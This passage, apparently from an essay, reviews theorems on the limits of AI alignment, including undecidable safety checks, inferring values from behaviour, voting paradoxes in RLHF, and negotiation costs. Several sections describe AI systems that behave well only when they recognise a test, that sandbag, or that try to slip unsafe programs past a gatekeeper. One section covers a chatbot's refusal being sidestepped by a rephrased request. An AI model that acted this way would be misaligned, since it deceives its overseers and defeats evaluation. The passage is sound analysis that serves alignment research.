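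There is also no general method that can confirm every case in which a program meets the duty to answer, or every case in which a program violates it. One program runs C for n steps when customer n arrives, and answers unless C has stopped by then. It answers every customer exactly when C runs forever. Another program runs C to the end before answering anyone, so it leaves its customers waiting forever exactly when C runs forever.

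A more general theorem explains the pattern. For rules about visible behaviour, receipts can cover a whole category of programs only if a finite record of events is enough to place each program in the category and nothing the program does later can remove it. For example, a finite record can show that a program has opened the safe, but not that it never will. Pérez-Acle concludes that rules should require something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed approval before it acts. This is good advice, but it has limits, because a signature before the assistant's first order guarantees nothing about its second, and most of what people fear from AI involves things a system must never do.

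Adding rules to a proof system still leaves some safe programs that it can't prove safe. If the system never proves anything false and its proof checker is n bits long, one such program is about n bits long. This program searches for a proof in that system that it is safe, and does something unsafe only if it finds one. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and act unsafely, so the system would have proved something false. The system therefore contains no such proof, and the program searches forever without doing anything unsafe.

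### What a time limit changes

Real programs don't run forever. If the laboratory stops every program after T steps, every question about the three rules becomes decidable. The laboratory can find out whether a program opens the safe in that time by running it for T steps in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can do no damage.

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is never wrong must spend essentially the whole of T on some programs. The proof uses a version of Contrary that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early, Contrary has time left to do this. He also tested eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran the program for the full limit was right, and it was right every time. The other seven took shortcuts, such as running the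 program for half the limit, scanning its code for the forbidden command or tossing a coin.

The same reasoning deals with the objection that real computers have finite memory. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different states, so after 2ᵐ steps it has either stopped or begun to repeat itself. In principle, this makes every such program checkable. But 300 bits, enough for 37 characters of text, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, and in the worst case the checker needs about that many steps. It also needs more memory than the programs it checks. Melo and colleagues similarly argue that checking one computer takes a larger one, which can only be checked by one that is larger still.

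Still, sandboxing a program and blocking the forbidden command takes about as much computation as running the program normally, and nobody has to decide in advance whether the program is safe. But somebody must recognise the forbidden act when it happens. Pérez-Acle notes that in his model this act is a specified event, not a model of harm. An order for nerve gas is easy to spot, but the first step of a plan that causes harm two years later may look like any other purchase.

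### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

Theorems about all programs don't show how often the difficulty arises. Pérez-Acle measured this by generating 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and testing each for a fixed number of steps. Only 1.6% were unsafe. Of the unsafe programs at the greatest length, a test of 8 steps wrongly passed 30.2%, a test of 16 steps 2.9% and a test of 32 steps 0.2%. A test of 64 steps passed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more passed none.

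However long it ran, the test for confidentiality wrongly forbade a small share of compliant programs, at most 0.37% once it ran for 64 steps or more. It wrongly forbade 5,433 programs when run for 1,024 steps and 5,434 when run for 4,096. Each of these programs published the same endless sequence for both memos but at different speeds, so one report was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

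Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". This is only partly reassuring for AI, because random strings of instructions are a poor model of the programs a capable system writes, and a system trying to get past the gatekeeper would look for the rare cases. Pérez-Acle's Goldbach program, for example, passed every test up to a million steps. However, if the gatekeeper refuses whatever it can't clear and its receipts are sound, such a system can't get an unsafe program admitted. It can only write safe programs that the gatekeeper wrongly refuses.

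The paper does not claim that finite rules are impossible, since each of the three rules can be stated briefly and exactly in arithmetic and lacks only a procedure for checking it. It also does not claim that AI agents now in use fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless, and it does not estimate how likely harm is.

### Ways round the theorems

One of Pérez-Acle's example programs has two instructions, which put a number in memory and then return it. Anyone who reads this program can see that it never opens the safe, never leaks and always answers. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because undecidability applies to questions about infinitely many programs. For any single program, either a checker that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. Finding out which checker is right may be as easy as reading two lines or as hard as settling Goldbach's conjecture.

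So a gatekeeper can demand proof of safety and reject anything without it. Linux has such a checker for eBPF programs, small extensions that run in the core of the operating system. It admits only those it can prove safe. With *proof-carrying code*, a program's author has to supply the proof, and the gatekeeper only checks it, which is usually much easier than finding it.

The drawback is that safe programs get turned away. Pérez-Acle measured this on every possible machine of a very small type, using the crudest rule available. The rule admits a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. It never let in a forbidden machine, but it admitted only 71.9% of the permitted machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Whether this matters depends on which programs get turned away. A short program that orders gloves can probably come with a proof that it is safe.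 Nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network will behave well in general, which research on "guaranteed safe AI" is trying to do.

Melo and colleagues propose building the system out of verified parts. They too prove that no checker works for arbitrary AI models, even with a perfect "judge" function that marks each output acceptable or not. But they stress that this result is about arbitrary models. If the basic parts have the desired property, and every permitted way of combining them preserves it, then every system built that way has it too, and there are infinitely many such systems.

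Their main example is an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations and so always stops. If its input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and one could in principle give the judge the output for each. In practice, this soon becomes infeasible as inputs get longer. At 10¹⁸ tests per second, testing every ten-character message (80 bits) would take two weeks, every eleven-character message ten years, and every twelve-character message 2,500 years.

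They therefore suggest a filter. The judge checks each output as the network produces it, and if the judge rejects one, the system sends a harmless default instead. This works for any model that stops, whatever its internal structure. But an AI agent runs a model repeatedly in a loop that may never end, and Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* how that breaks the guarantee. Adding a counter that forces the loop to end restores the guarantee. They admit that always stopping makes a system checkable but not necessarily aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

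That difficulty is larger than it sounds because safety, unlike stopping, may not carry over from parts to wholes. Two parts that each stop will also stop when one runs after the other. But a laboratory could reasonably order either bleach or ammonia, and together they give off a toxic gas. A judge that looks at one order at a time will approve both, so it has to consider the whole history of orders and what people are likely to do with them. Gumbau Mezquita's point about systems that rewrite themselves is a stronger objection to checking the network once than to using the filter, which keeps working after the network changes as long as the network can't alter the filter.

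Settling for a low probability of error is the remaining way out, and here it matters what the probability is about. Suppose the checker may toss coins but must be right with a probability of at least two thirds on *every* program. Pérez-Acle shows that this gains nothing, since one could turn such a checker into one that is always right, which can't exist. The gain comes from accepting mistakes on programs that are unlikely to turn up. His random programs show how small the risk can then become, but a laboratory that relies on this needs to know what its system is likely to do in use. (Even then, a finite set of tests may fit several different sets of values.)

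### A news story from 1953

In autumn 2026 the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна (RBC-Ukraine) reported that fundamental mathematical limits make it impossible for AI to be 100% predictable and safe. It credited research in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*. The only theorem about program safety in the article is Rice's, which it dates to 1953, the year Rice published his paper in that journal. The credited research is therefore almost certainly Rice's 73-year-old paper. The article does not mention Pérez-Acle's paper, which does contain new theorems.

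Most of the rest of the article is arithmetic about a courier's possible routes between cities. The article also warns that six safety settings with ten options each give a million combinations, which is not many for a computer. It reports that scientists have given up on proving safety mathematically and rely on limited tests, but the Linux checker routinely proves programs safe.

### The four tests

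The undecidability theorems are valid. Alfonseca and colleagues' argument is weak where it moves from a claim about all programs to a claim about any superintelligent machine, and the harmless interpreter is a counterexample to that step.

A common objection to the impossibility arguments is that they assume unlimited memory, which no real system has. This is correct but weak, because checking a system with finite memory can still be hopelessly slow in the worst case. A better objection is that a developer only has to show that one system is safe, and can choose to build one that is easier to check.

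The theorems do not rule out any safe enough value function. Rice's theorem applies to safety only if some programs are safe. If none were, the question would be easy to decide, because a checker that always answered "unsafe" would never be wrong.

The fourth test is whether the argument still holds when the goal is made slightly weaker. It does if the weaker checker must still do fairly well on every program, as the results on coin tosses and calibrated probabilities show. It fails if the checker may reject any program it can't confirm is safe. A useful general AI system might still be one that every workable checker rejects, but none of these theorems shows that it must be.

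## Whether safe values can be identified from behaviour

People usually work out what others value by watching what they do. In the laboratory, the assistant watches the manager to learn what she wants, and the manager watches the assistant to find out whether it has learned the right thing. There are arguments that neither can infer the other's values from behaviour.

### A cup of tea

A drinks machine in the laboratory offers tea and water, and the manager takes tea every morning. She would do this if she liked tea, which is the obvious explanation, but also if she hated tea and always chose whatever she liked least, or if she didn't care and pressed the button from habit.

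| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of water | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | 1 | 0 | Highest value | Tea |
| Perverse tea-hater | −1 | 0 | Lowest value | Tea |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Always the same button | Tea |

Watching her for longer doesn't show whether she is rational or perverse. Suppose the machine starts to offer coffee, and she takes it only when the tea has run out. A rational manager who values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and water at 0 would make these choices, and so would a perverse one who values them at −2, −1 and 0. An assistant that is supposed to please her needs to know which she is, because it should give tea to the rational manager and withhold it from the perverse one.

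Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They split a person into a value function R, which they call a reward function, and a *planner* p, which turns what she wants into what she does and contains all her biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits her policy π when p(R) = π. They prove that for every R and every π, some planner meets this condition, since the planner that outputs π whatever R is always does. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any value function.

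Installing a coffee machine can end the observer's ignorance about coffee, but more data cannot remove this ambiguity, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The ambiguity can also lead to poor results. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that whatever a helper does without knowing R, there is some R for which its *regret*, the gap between the best possible result and the actual one, is at least half the largest possible.

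### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A perverse tea-hater is a silly explanation, and the usual remedy for silly explanations is Occam's razor, the rule that simpler ones are more likely to be true. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. They prove two results for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as putting a minus sign in front of something:

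- If (p, R) fits, its mirror image (−p, −R) fits too and is almost equally simple. Here −p is the planner that does with any value function what p would do with its opposite.
- Three empty explanations are always close to the simplest that fit. In one, the person wants nothing and just does what she does. In another, every act is exactly what she wants at that moment, and in the third, every act is exactly what she wants least.

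The empty explanations are among the shortest that fit the behaviour. Applying p to R gives π, so the program for any pair that fits can't be much shorter than the program for π alone, and an empty explanation adds only a few instructions to that program. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule them out.

Explanations that are "almost equally simple" can still differ greatly in probability. Simplicity rules commonly halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so an explanation 20 bits shorter than its mirror image would be about a million times more likely. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the true explanation is the shorter one.

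Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably longer than the empty ones. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An explanation that separates wishes from mistakes has to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of the purchases doesn't contain that information. The conjecture is plausible, but if brains compute with something like goals and plans, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain them. The true explanation would then be as short as the empty ones, and an observer would still need a way to choose between them.

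Physics has the same difficulty, but it rarely matters there. A physicist explains a ball's flight by a law of motion and a starting position, but someone else could treat the entire flight as a law and omit the starting position. An engineer who only wants to know where the ball lands can use either explanation. For an assistant, the choice between explanations that predict the same behaviour matters, because it will act on the manager's wishes as well as predict the manager's behaviour.

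### What an observer may assume

An obvious way to avoid the theorems' conclusion is to assume something about people, as Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend. They call such an assumption *normative* because it concerns what counts as a reasonable wish or a rational choice, and no amount of observation can supply it.

A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If the manager takes tea on 73 mornings out of 100, tea must be worth about 1 more to her than water, since e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. If water were worth 1 more to her than tea, she would take tea on only about 27 mornings. The assumption therefore rules out the mirror-image explanation that she dislikes tea, but it leads to wrong conclusions when people's mistakes are systematic. An assistant that relied on it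 and watched a smoker buy cigarettes every day would conclude that the smoker had no wish to quit.

People do better than this when interpreting one another. They distinguish habits from wishes and often agree about which is which. Because the theorems also apply to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. This is encouraging because an AI system can learn how people judge one another even if it can't derive those judgements from scratch. Its designers still have to make the modest decision to count those judgements as evidence of what people want.

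The judgements vary. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and the order of questions can change what people report about their own values. This variation, like the dispute over antibodies, matters much less if the value function only has to be safe enough.

Evidence other than behaviour can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which beats everything he could have except four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She might want money and expect to win because of her cards, or she might want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. The call is the same either way, but the program that produces it is different. If she wants money, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half. If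 she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls when it is below one half. Anyone who could read Alice's program could tell which she wanted, provided that the label "chance of winning" in it really stood for her chance of winning.

Even a correct explanation of a person's behaviour would not make a system safe. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine built to fulfil a person's wishes would do so better by overriding her choices whenever she pursued those wishes badly. The same danger arises in assistance games, in which a machine helps a person while learning what she wants.

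### "Until January 1, 2026"

The tea problem hardly matters to the manager watching the assistant. She could accept an assistant that ordered the right supplies in every possible situation, even if it did so out of a desire to ruin the laboratory. Her difficulty is that she has seen how it behaves in only some situations.

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks this difficulty is fatal. Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, summarises for readers of Scientific American what he calls a proof, published in the journal *AI & Society*. The argument is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots:

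1. A language model could have learned any of a practically infinite number of rules for responding to situations.
2. Researchers can observe it, from outside or inside, in only a tiny fraction of those situations.
3. Whatever they observe, infinitely many bad rules fit the evidence as well as the good one does.
4. So no evidence can show which rule the model has learned until it misbehaves.
5. So nobody can reliably align it.

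In his example for step 3, one rule is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie after that. That date has passed, but the same rule with a later date fits the evidence just as well.

Step 3 is true, but the same problem arises for anything we learn from observation. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with emeralds. Call a thing "grue" if it is first examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. In practice, people still expect those emeralds to be green. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the "no free lunch" theorems about learning as a formal version of this riddle.

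If step 4 followed from step 3, it would also defeat Arvan's own proposal. He thinks people can get adequate behaviour from AI systems the way they get it from each other, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. All the evidence that deterrence works comes from the past, so it fits equally well with the rule that deterrence works only until next January.

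### Gravity and trained networks

*Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, makes this comparison. There are infinitely many theories in which gravity fails in some future year, and only one in which it never fails. The questioner accepted that people are justified in preferring the simple theory for gravity, but not for a language model, because training can have complicated and unintended effects.

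Infinitely many bad rules can together have a small probability. Suppose the manager gives the plain rule a probability of 99% and divides the remaining 1% among the rules with a date, giving half of it to the rule with tomorrow's date, a quarter to the next day's, and so on for ever. The number of bad rules is therefore not a problem in itself, but she needs a good reason to start from 99%.

A tester has a reason to doubt that a trained network follows a rule that changes its behaviour on an arbitrary date. The network would need internal machinery to make the change, and training would not favour that machinery if the rewards never depended on that date. A language model also has no clock and gets the date from its input, so a tester can test how it will behave next January by telling it that next January has come.

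Occam's razor gives much less reason to reject rules that come naturally. In CoinRun, "run to the right" was if anything simpler than "find the coin", and "keep these twenty reagents in stock" is a plausible rule for the laboratory assistant to have learned. Occam's razor therefore lets us dismiss Arvan's midnight example, but not the failures that experimenters have produced. Incidents with deployed chatbots, several of which Arvan lists, also suggest that unwelcome rules aren't rare.

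One reply on the forum was that engineers have better tools than testing. In 1994 Intel spent $475 million recalling a processor that sometimes divided incorrectly. Nobody can test a divider on every pair of numbers, so Intel turned to *formal verification*, mathematical proof that a design does what it should, and has avoided another major recall of that kind. This is a good answer to the claim that finite evidence can never settle how a device behaves on untested inputs. It helps less with a neural network, because nobody designed the network's internal steps and nobody can yet specify what a proof of good values would have to prove. Seth Herd replied that permanent alignment is impossible in the limit, but that the failure could take far longer than the universe has left. That addresses the worry that alignment won't last forever, but not the case of a model that has already learned a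 bad rule and hasn't yet encountered a situation where it applies.

### When the system can recognise the test

An AI system, unlike gravity, might behave differently when someone is measuring it. If the assistant can tell that the manager is testing it, "behave well during tests" is a simple rule that fits every result she will ever get. Unlike a switch at a random midnight, this rule could be useful to a system with bad goals. Arvan makes this point too, claiming that language models detect when people are testing them and hide what they can do.

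Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives the problem a formal statement. A hypothesis θ specifies how a system acts after any history of interaction h, given a signal z that carries some information about whether it is in a test. His theorem has three assumptions:

1. The tester observes only a finite set of histories.
2. Some of the hypotheses under consideration let the system's behaviour depend on z.
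3. Two of the hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree on everything in the tests and differ elsewhere.

Then no test of that kind can distinguish θ from θ′, because both give every possible set of results the same probability. The theorem is correct, but the third assumption nearly contains the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro does not present it as a universal impossibility. The theorem is useful because it makes clear that more testing of the same kind doesn't help, but it doesn't establish whether training would ever produce the bad hypothesis.

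He illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that cross a grid with deadly lava in it. The safe route always has blue guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, while another avoids it where guardrails are dense and otherwise takes a short cut. In 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 9 times and the second 8. In 100,000 runs under the conditions of use, the first failed 24 times and the second 48,381.

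Santos-Grueiro then built a real example from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. He trained it to print a label meaning "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation, and a label meaning "comply" when they announced normal use. It did this perfectly on new questions. But when he reworded the announcements, it printed the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in two thirds of cases it printed no valid label. He takes this as further evidence that test results reveal little about what a model has learned. One possible remedy is to vary the wording of tests, which would have exposed the problem here, but a more capable system might recognise a test however it was worded.

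Santos-Grueiro trained this model to switch, so its behaviour does not show how often other models do the same. He cites earlier work in which models changed their behaviour when assessed, including by "sandbagging", or deliberately doing worse than they could.

The more useful part of his paper is a bound on how differently a system can behave in tests and in use. Let I be the information that a system's surroundings give it about which of the two it is in, measured in nats, a unit in which complete knowledge of a fair coin toss is about 0.69. Let V be the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any kind of action. If tests and real use are equally likely, then

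V ≤ √(2I).

If the system gets no information, V is zero and it must behave the same way in tests and in real cases. If I is 0.02, an act that never occurs in tests could occur in at most 20% of real cases. If I is 0.5, the bound is 100% and excludes nothing.

So the manager should make her tests hard to recognise, for instance by mixing invented requests with the real ones. This works for glove orders but not for the situations people worry about most, because nobody can give an AI system real control of a power grid as a test. As Arvan says, researchers can only simulate such control and hope that the results carry over. A system that recognises the simulation can tell that it is being tested, which is the signal Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes.

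### Looking inside

Alice's program revealed what her call did not, and an AI system's program can be inspected in a way that a human brain cannot. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that developers should design systems for such inspection from the start. It contrasts popular methods that show which parts of an input correlate with an output with methods that reveal causes. One causal method is *activation patching*, in which a researcher copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another and sees whether the output changes. The manager could copy whatever activity seems to represent "this is a test" into a run with a real order. If the order changed, she would have found an internal switch that no test of behaviour could show her.

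Arvan thinks that looking inside a model fails for the same reason as testing. The AI company Anthropic reported that it had found millions of concepts inside a language model. Arvan replies that his proof rules this out, because researchers have watched those concepts at work in only a few situations. He is right that a pattern of activity that has meant "test" a thousand times may mean something else the next time. But researchers also have every number in the network, and these numbers, together with the procedure for running it, determine what it will do on every input. If two networks will respond differently next January, they must already differ in their numbers or in how they run. Only one rule, rather than infinitely many, fits the complete program, and the difficulty is working out which.

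Identifying values by inspecting a system's internals may still be hopelessly hard. Rice's theorem rules out a general method that works for arbitrary programs, and nobody can understand a system just by reading its billions of numbers. The labelling problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised about Alice also applies here. A researcher who finds a pattern and names it "honesty" may have found honesty or something that accompanies it only during tests, and Santos-Grueiro considers telling these apart an open problem. Researchers can at least work on these difficulties, which is better than facing a problem that no evidence could solve.

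### Whether the arguments are decisive

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems are valid, and in one respect they are harder to avoid than the undecidability theorems, because accepting a little risk isn't enough. Mistaking a wish for its opposite is the largest possible error, and behaviour and simplicity together don't guarantee even a 60% chance of avoiding it. But the theorems apply only to a designer who assumes nothing about people, which no designer has to do. Assuming merely that people seldom choose what they like least is enough to rule out the explanation that someone who regularly chooses tea hates it.

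Arvan's argument is valid only if "reliably" means "with certainty". It also can't show that safe values don't exist, since the good rule is always among those that fit the evidence. Gumbau Mezquita sets a similarly high standard by counting a system as misaligned if it violates the rule on a single input. To establish that a system is safe enough, a developer only has to show that the dangerous possibilities are unlikely.

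Tests that a system recognises can't distinguish a safe system from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Suppose that before any testing, a manager thinks there is an 80% chance that her AI assistant is safe, a 15% chance that it is openly bad and a 5% chance that it is bad but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. A long series of recognisable tests will expose an openly bad assistant. If hers passes them all, the chance that it is bad but behaving well for the tests is 5 in 85, or about 6%, up from 5%. More tests of the same kind won't change that probability.

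## Whether one value function can satisfy conflicting people and demands

Even if the assistant could read everybody's wishes correctly, the people in the laboratory would still want different things, and the assistant has only one value function.

### A vote about antibodies

A laboratory needs antibodies for an experiment. It can buy cheap ones raised in rabbits, buy expensive synthetic ones, or cancel the experiment. The doctoral student trusts the rabbit antibodies most but would accept either kind, the technician objects to using animals, and the manager wants to save money.

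| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Rabbit | Synthetic | Cancel |
| Technician | Synthetic | Cancel | Rabbit |
| Manager | Cancel | Rabbit | Synthetic |

If they vote on two options at a time, rabbit beats synthetic, synthetic beats cancelling, and cancelling beats rabbit, each by two to one. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. No value function that gives each option a number can reproduce them, because the number for rabbit would have to be larger than itself. If they vote in two rounds instead, whoever sets the order can pick the winner. For example, someone who wants synthetic antibodies can have the group vote on rabbit against cancelling first, because cancelling will win and then lose to synthetic.

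Other voting rules have problems too. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No such rule can meet all these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is consistent: if it puts a above b and b above c, it puts a above c.
- If everybody prefers a to b, the group ranking puts a above b.
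- The group's order of a and b depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting breaks the consistency condition, and rules that award points break the condition about pairs. Suppose a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and a third none. Three students rank rabbit, synthetic, cancel, while two technicians rank synthetic, cancel, rabbit. Synthetic wins by 7 points to 6. If the technicians move cancel to last place, rabbit wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank rabbit against synthetic.

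### Electing a chatbot's answers

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward function to the raters' choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. When raters disagree, the developers have to combine their judgements, much as an election combines votes.

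In Mishra's example, 30% of raters rank three answers 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Answer 2 wins if the rule is to pick the answer with the most first choices. If the rule is instead to eliminate the answer with the fewest first choices and transfer its votes to those raters' second choice, answer 3 is eliminated and answer 1 wins by 55% to 45%. (Mishra gives the two winners the wrong way round.) Two companies with identical raters could therefore train different models if they used different voting rules, and Mishra sensibly wants developers to disclose theirs.

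He also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. It shows that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences while giving at least two people the final say over one private matter each. Sen's example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and failing that would read it himself. If each man controls his own reading, "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it", and "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, which completes a circle. (Mishra's own version, about a chatbot's statements on a political party, contains a slip and gives a consistent ranking, but Sen's theorem is sound.)

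Mishra concludes that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible and that every model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorems don't support this, because they show only that any rule breaks a condition for *some* combination of preferences, not for every group of users. Breaking a condition can also be fairly harmless, as when Prude and Lewd each decide for themselves even though both prefer the opposite result.

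### Four worlds

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, is less worried about Arrow's theorem, partly because an AI system may be able to compare how much different people gain or lose. He worries more about conflicts between moral principles, which can arise even in one person's thinking. His examples of systems that face such conflicts include autonomous weapons and software that allocates doctors' time.

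He draws on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved several impossibility theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations that differ in size and welfare. One of them has four conditions, which in slightly simplified form are:

- *Quality*: some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- *Addition*: making everybody better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
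- *Equality*: if a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for everybody to live equally, slightly above the level of the worst off.
- *Dominance*: if two populations are the same size and everyone in each is equally well off, the one with higher welfare is better.

Suppose ten people with a welfare of 100 are enough to satisfy Quality, and 990 badly off people are enough for Equality.

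| World | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 at 101 and 990 at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,000 at 2 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,000 at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

By Addition, World 2 is at least as good as World 1. By Equality, World 3 is at least as good as World 2, and by Dominance, World 4 is better than World 3. So World 4 is better than World 1. But by Quality, World 1 is at least as good as World 4.

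Any value function that ranks all four worlds must violate at least one condition. Ranking by total welfare puts World 4 above World 1, which violates Quality. Ranking by average welfare puts World 1 above World 2, which violates Addition, even though the original ten people are better off in World 2 and the newcomers are glad to be alive. Combining the two fails once the population is large enough. If the score is the total plus 100 times the average, World 1 gets 11,000 and World 4 only 3,300, but a world of 10,000 people at 3 would get 30,300. Eckersley argues that more elaborate formulas, and "parliaments" in which moral theories vote, don't avoid the problem. Learning from human feedback doesn't avoid it either if the system ends up with a complete ranking.

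He therefore recommends that systems making high-stakes decisions should not rank everything. One method is a *partial order*, which may leave two outcomes unranked. He proves that the system must then leave at least two comparisons in the circle unranked. If it ranked World 2 at least as high as World 1, World 3 at least as high as World 2, and World 4 above World 3, it would have to rank World 4 above World 1, so it can't leave only that last comparison unranked.

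The other method gives each comparison a probability. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 100%, which means at least one must be 25% or more. For a circle with n steps, that minimum is 1/n.

This is good advice about what kind of value function to build, and it leaves many kinds to choose from. It is harder to say what a system should do when it can't rank its options. Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random or doing more research, and admits that none of these is ideal. He also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives will not disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof, and his suggestion of doing more research counts against the conjecture, since a system researching a hard moral question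 has a reason to acquire more computers.

### The cost of reaching agreement

People who could eventually agree might still take too long to do so. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), the published version of *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), gives bounds on how long agreement takes. In its model, N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives. Each objective is a function that gives every possible situation a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and information, and they finish when, for every objective and every pair of agents, their expected scores differ by at most ε, with a probability above 1 − δ.

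Nayebi proves that in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. With 5 objectives and 10 agents, MN² is 500, and with 50 objectives and 1,000 agents it is 50 million. The bound holds even with unlimited computing power, so greater intelligence can't overcome it.

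The bound doesn't make agreement impossible. For perfect reasoners, Nayebi gives a procedure that always succeeds, using a number of messages polynomial in M, N, 1/ε, 1/δ and D, the number of possible situations. Real agents have to estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, which can be far slower. For two such agents with one objective, the same initial beliefs and a loose tolerance of one half, he calculates a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. This figure is an upper bound for one procedure, so a better one might be much faster. But he also proves that any such sampling procedure can need a number of steps exponential in D when the agents disagree about something very rare.

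The model leaves out much of what people mean by a conflict of values. All the agents use the same scoring functions and disagree only about how well the actual situation scores. If the technician and the student knew all the same facts and still cared differently about rabbits, exchanging information would not resolve their disagreement. Nayebi's practical conclusion is still sensible that developers should give a system a few objectives people can agree on, such as keeping it corrigible, rather than all human values. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* reports a related trade-off, in which RLHF cannot simultaneously represent diverse values closely, remain computationally tractable and resist attack.

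### Advice that an attacker can read

Demands can conflict even when everyone agrees whose interests should come first. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said instead that they suspected a coworker of planning this against them, it listed the tactics to watch for, but a bully could get the same list by making the same claim.

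They model the problem as a game with three players. A defender and an attacker each choose a strategy, and whatever one gains the other loses. Both know the rules but have limited computing power. An AI with unlimited computing power gives advice, but it doesn't know who is asking. Their main theorem is that three conditions can't all hold:

1. In every game of this type, the advice lets the defender compute her best strategy.
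2. In at least one game, it doesn't let the attacker compute his.
3. Both players get the same advice and everything needed to interpret it.

The proof relies on being able to work out one player's best strategy from the other's. Suppose a guard can watch either a freezer or a storeroom, and a thief can raid either. The laboratory loses 3 if the thief raids an unguarded freezer, 1 if he raids an unguarded storeroom, and nothing if he raids a guarded place. The guard should watch the freezer with probability 3/4, because the expected loss is then 3/4 wherever the thief goes. A thief who learns this plan knows that the guard sometimes watches each place, so he should raid the freezer with the probability q that makes both places equally good for the guard to watch. Then 1 − q = 3q, so q = 1/4.

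Anyone can solve this small game unaided. In large games, finding a best strategy from scratch is harder than working it out from the opponent's. In the general theorem, the difference is only that the first task probably has to be done step by step, while many processors working in parallel can do the second quickly. Mattsson and colleagues therefore add a game in which a defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets. Her best plan shows whether the guards can be split into two groups of exactly equal strength. Nobody knows an efficient general method for answering that question, and the attacker's best strategy depends on the answer.

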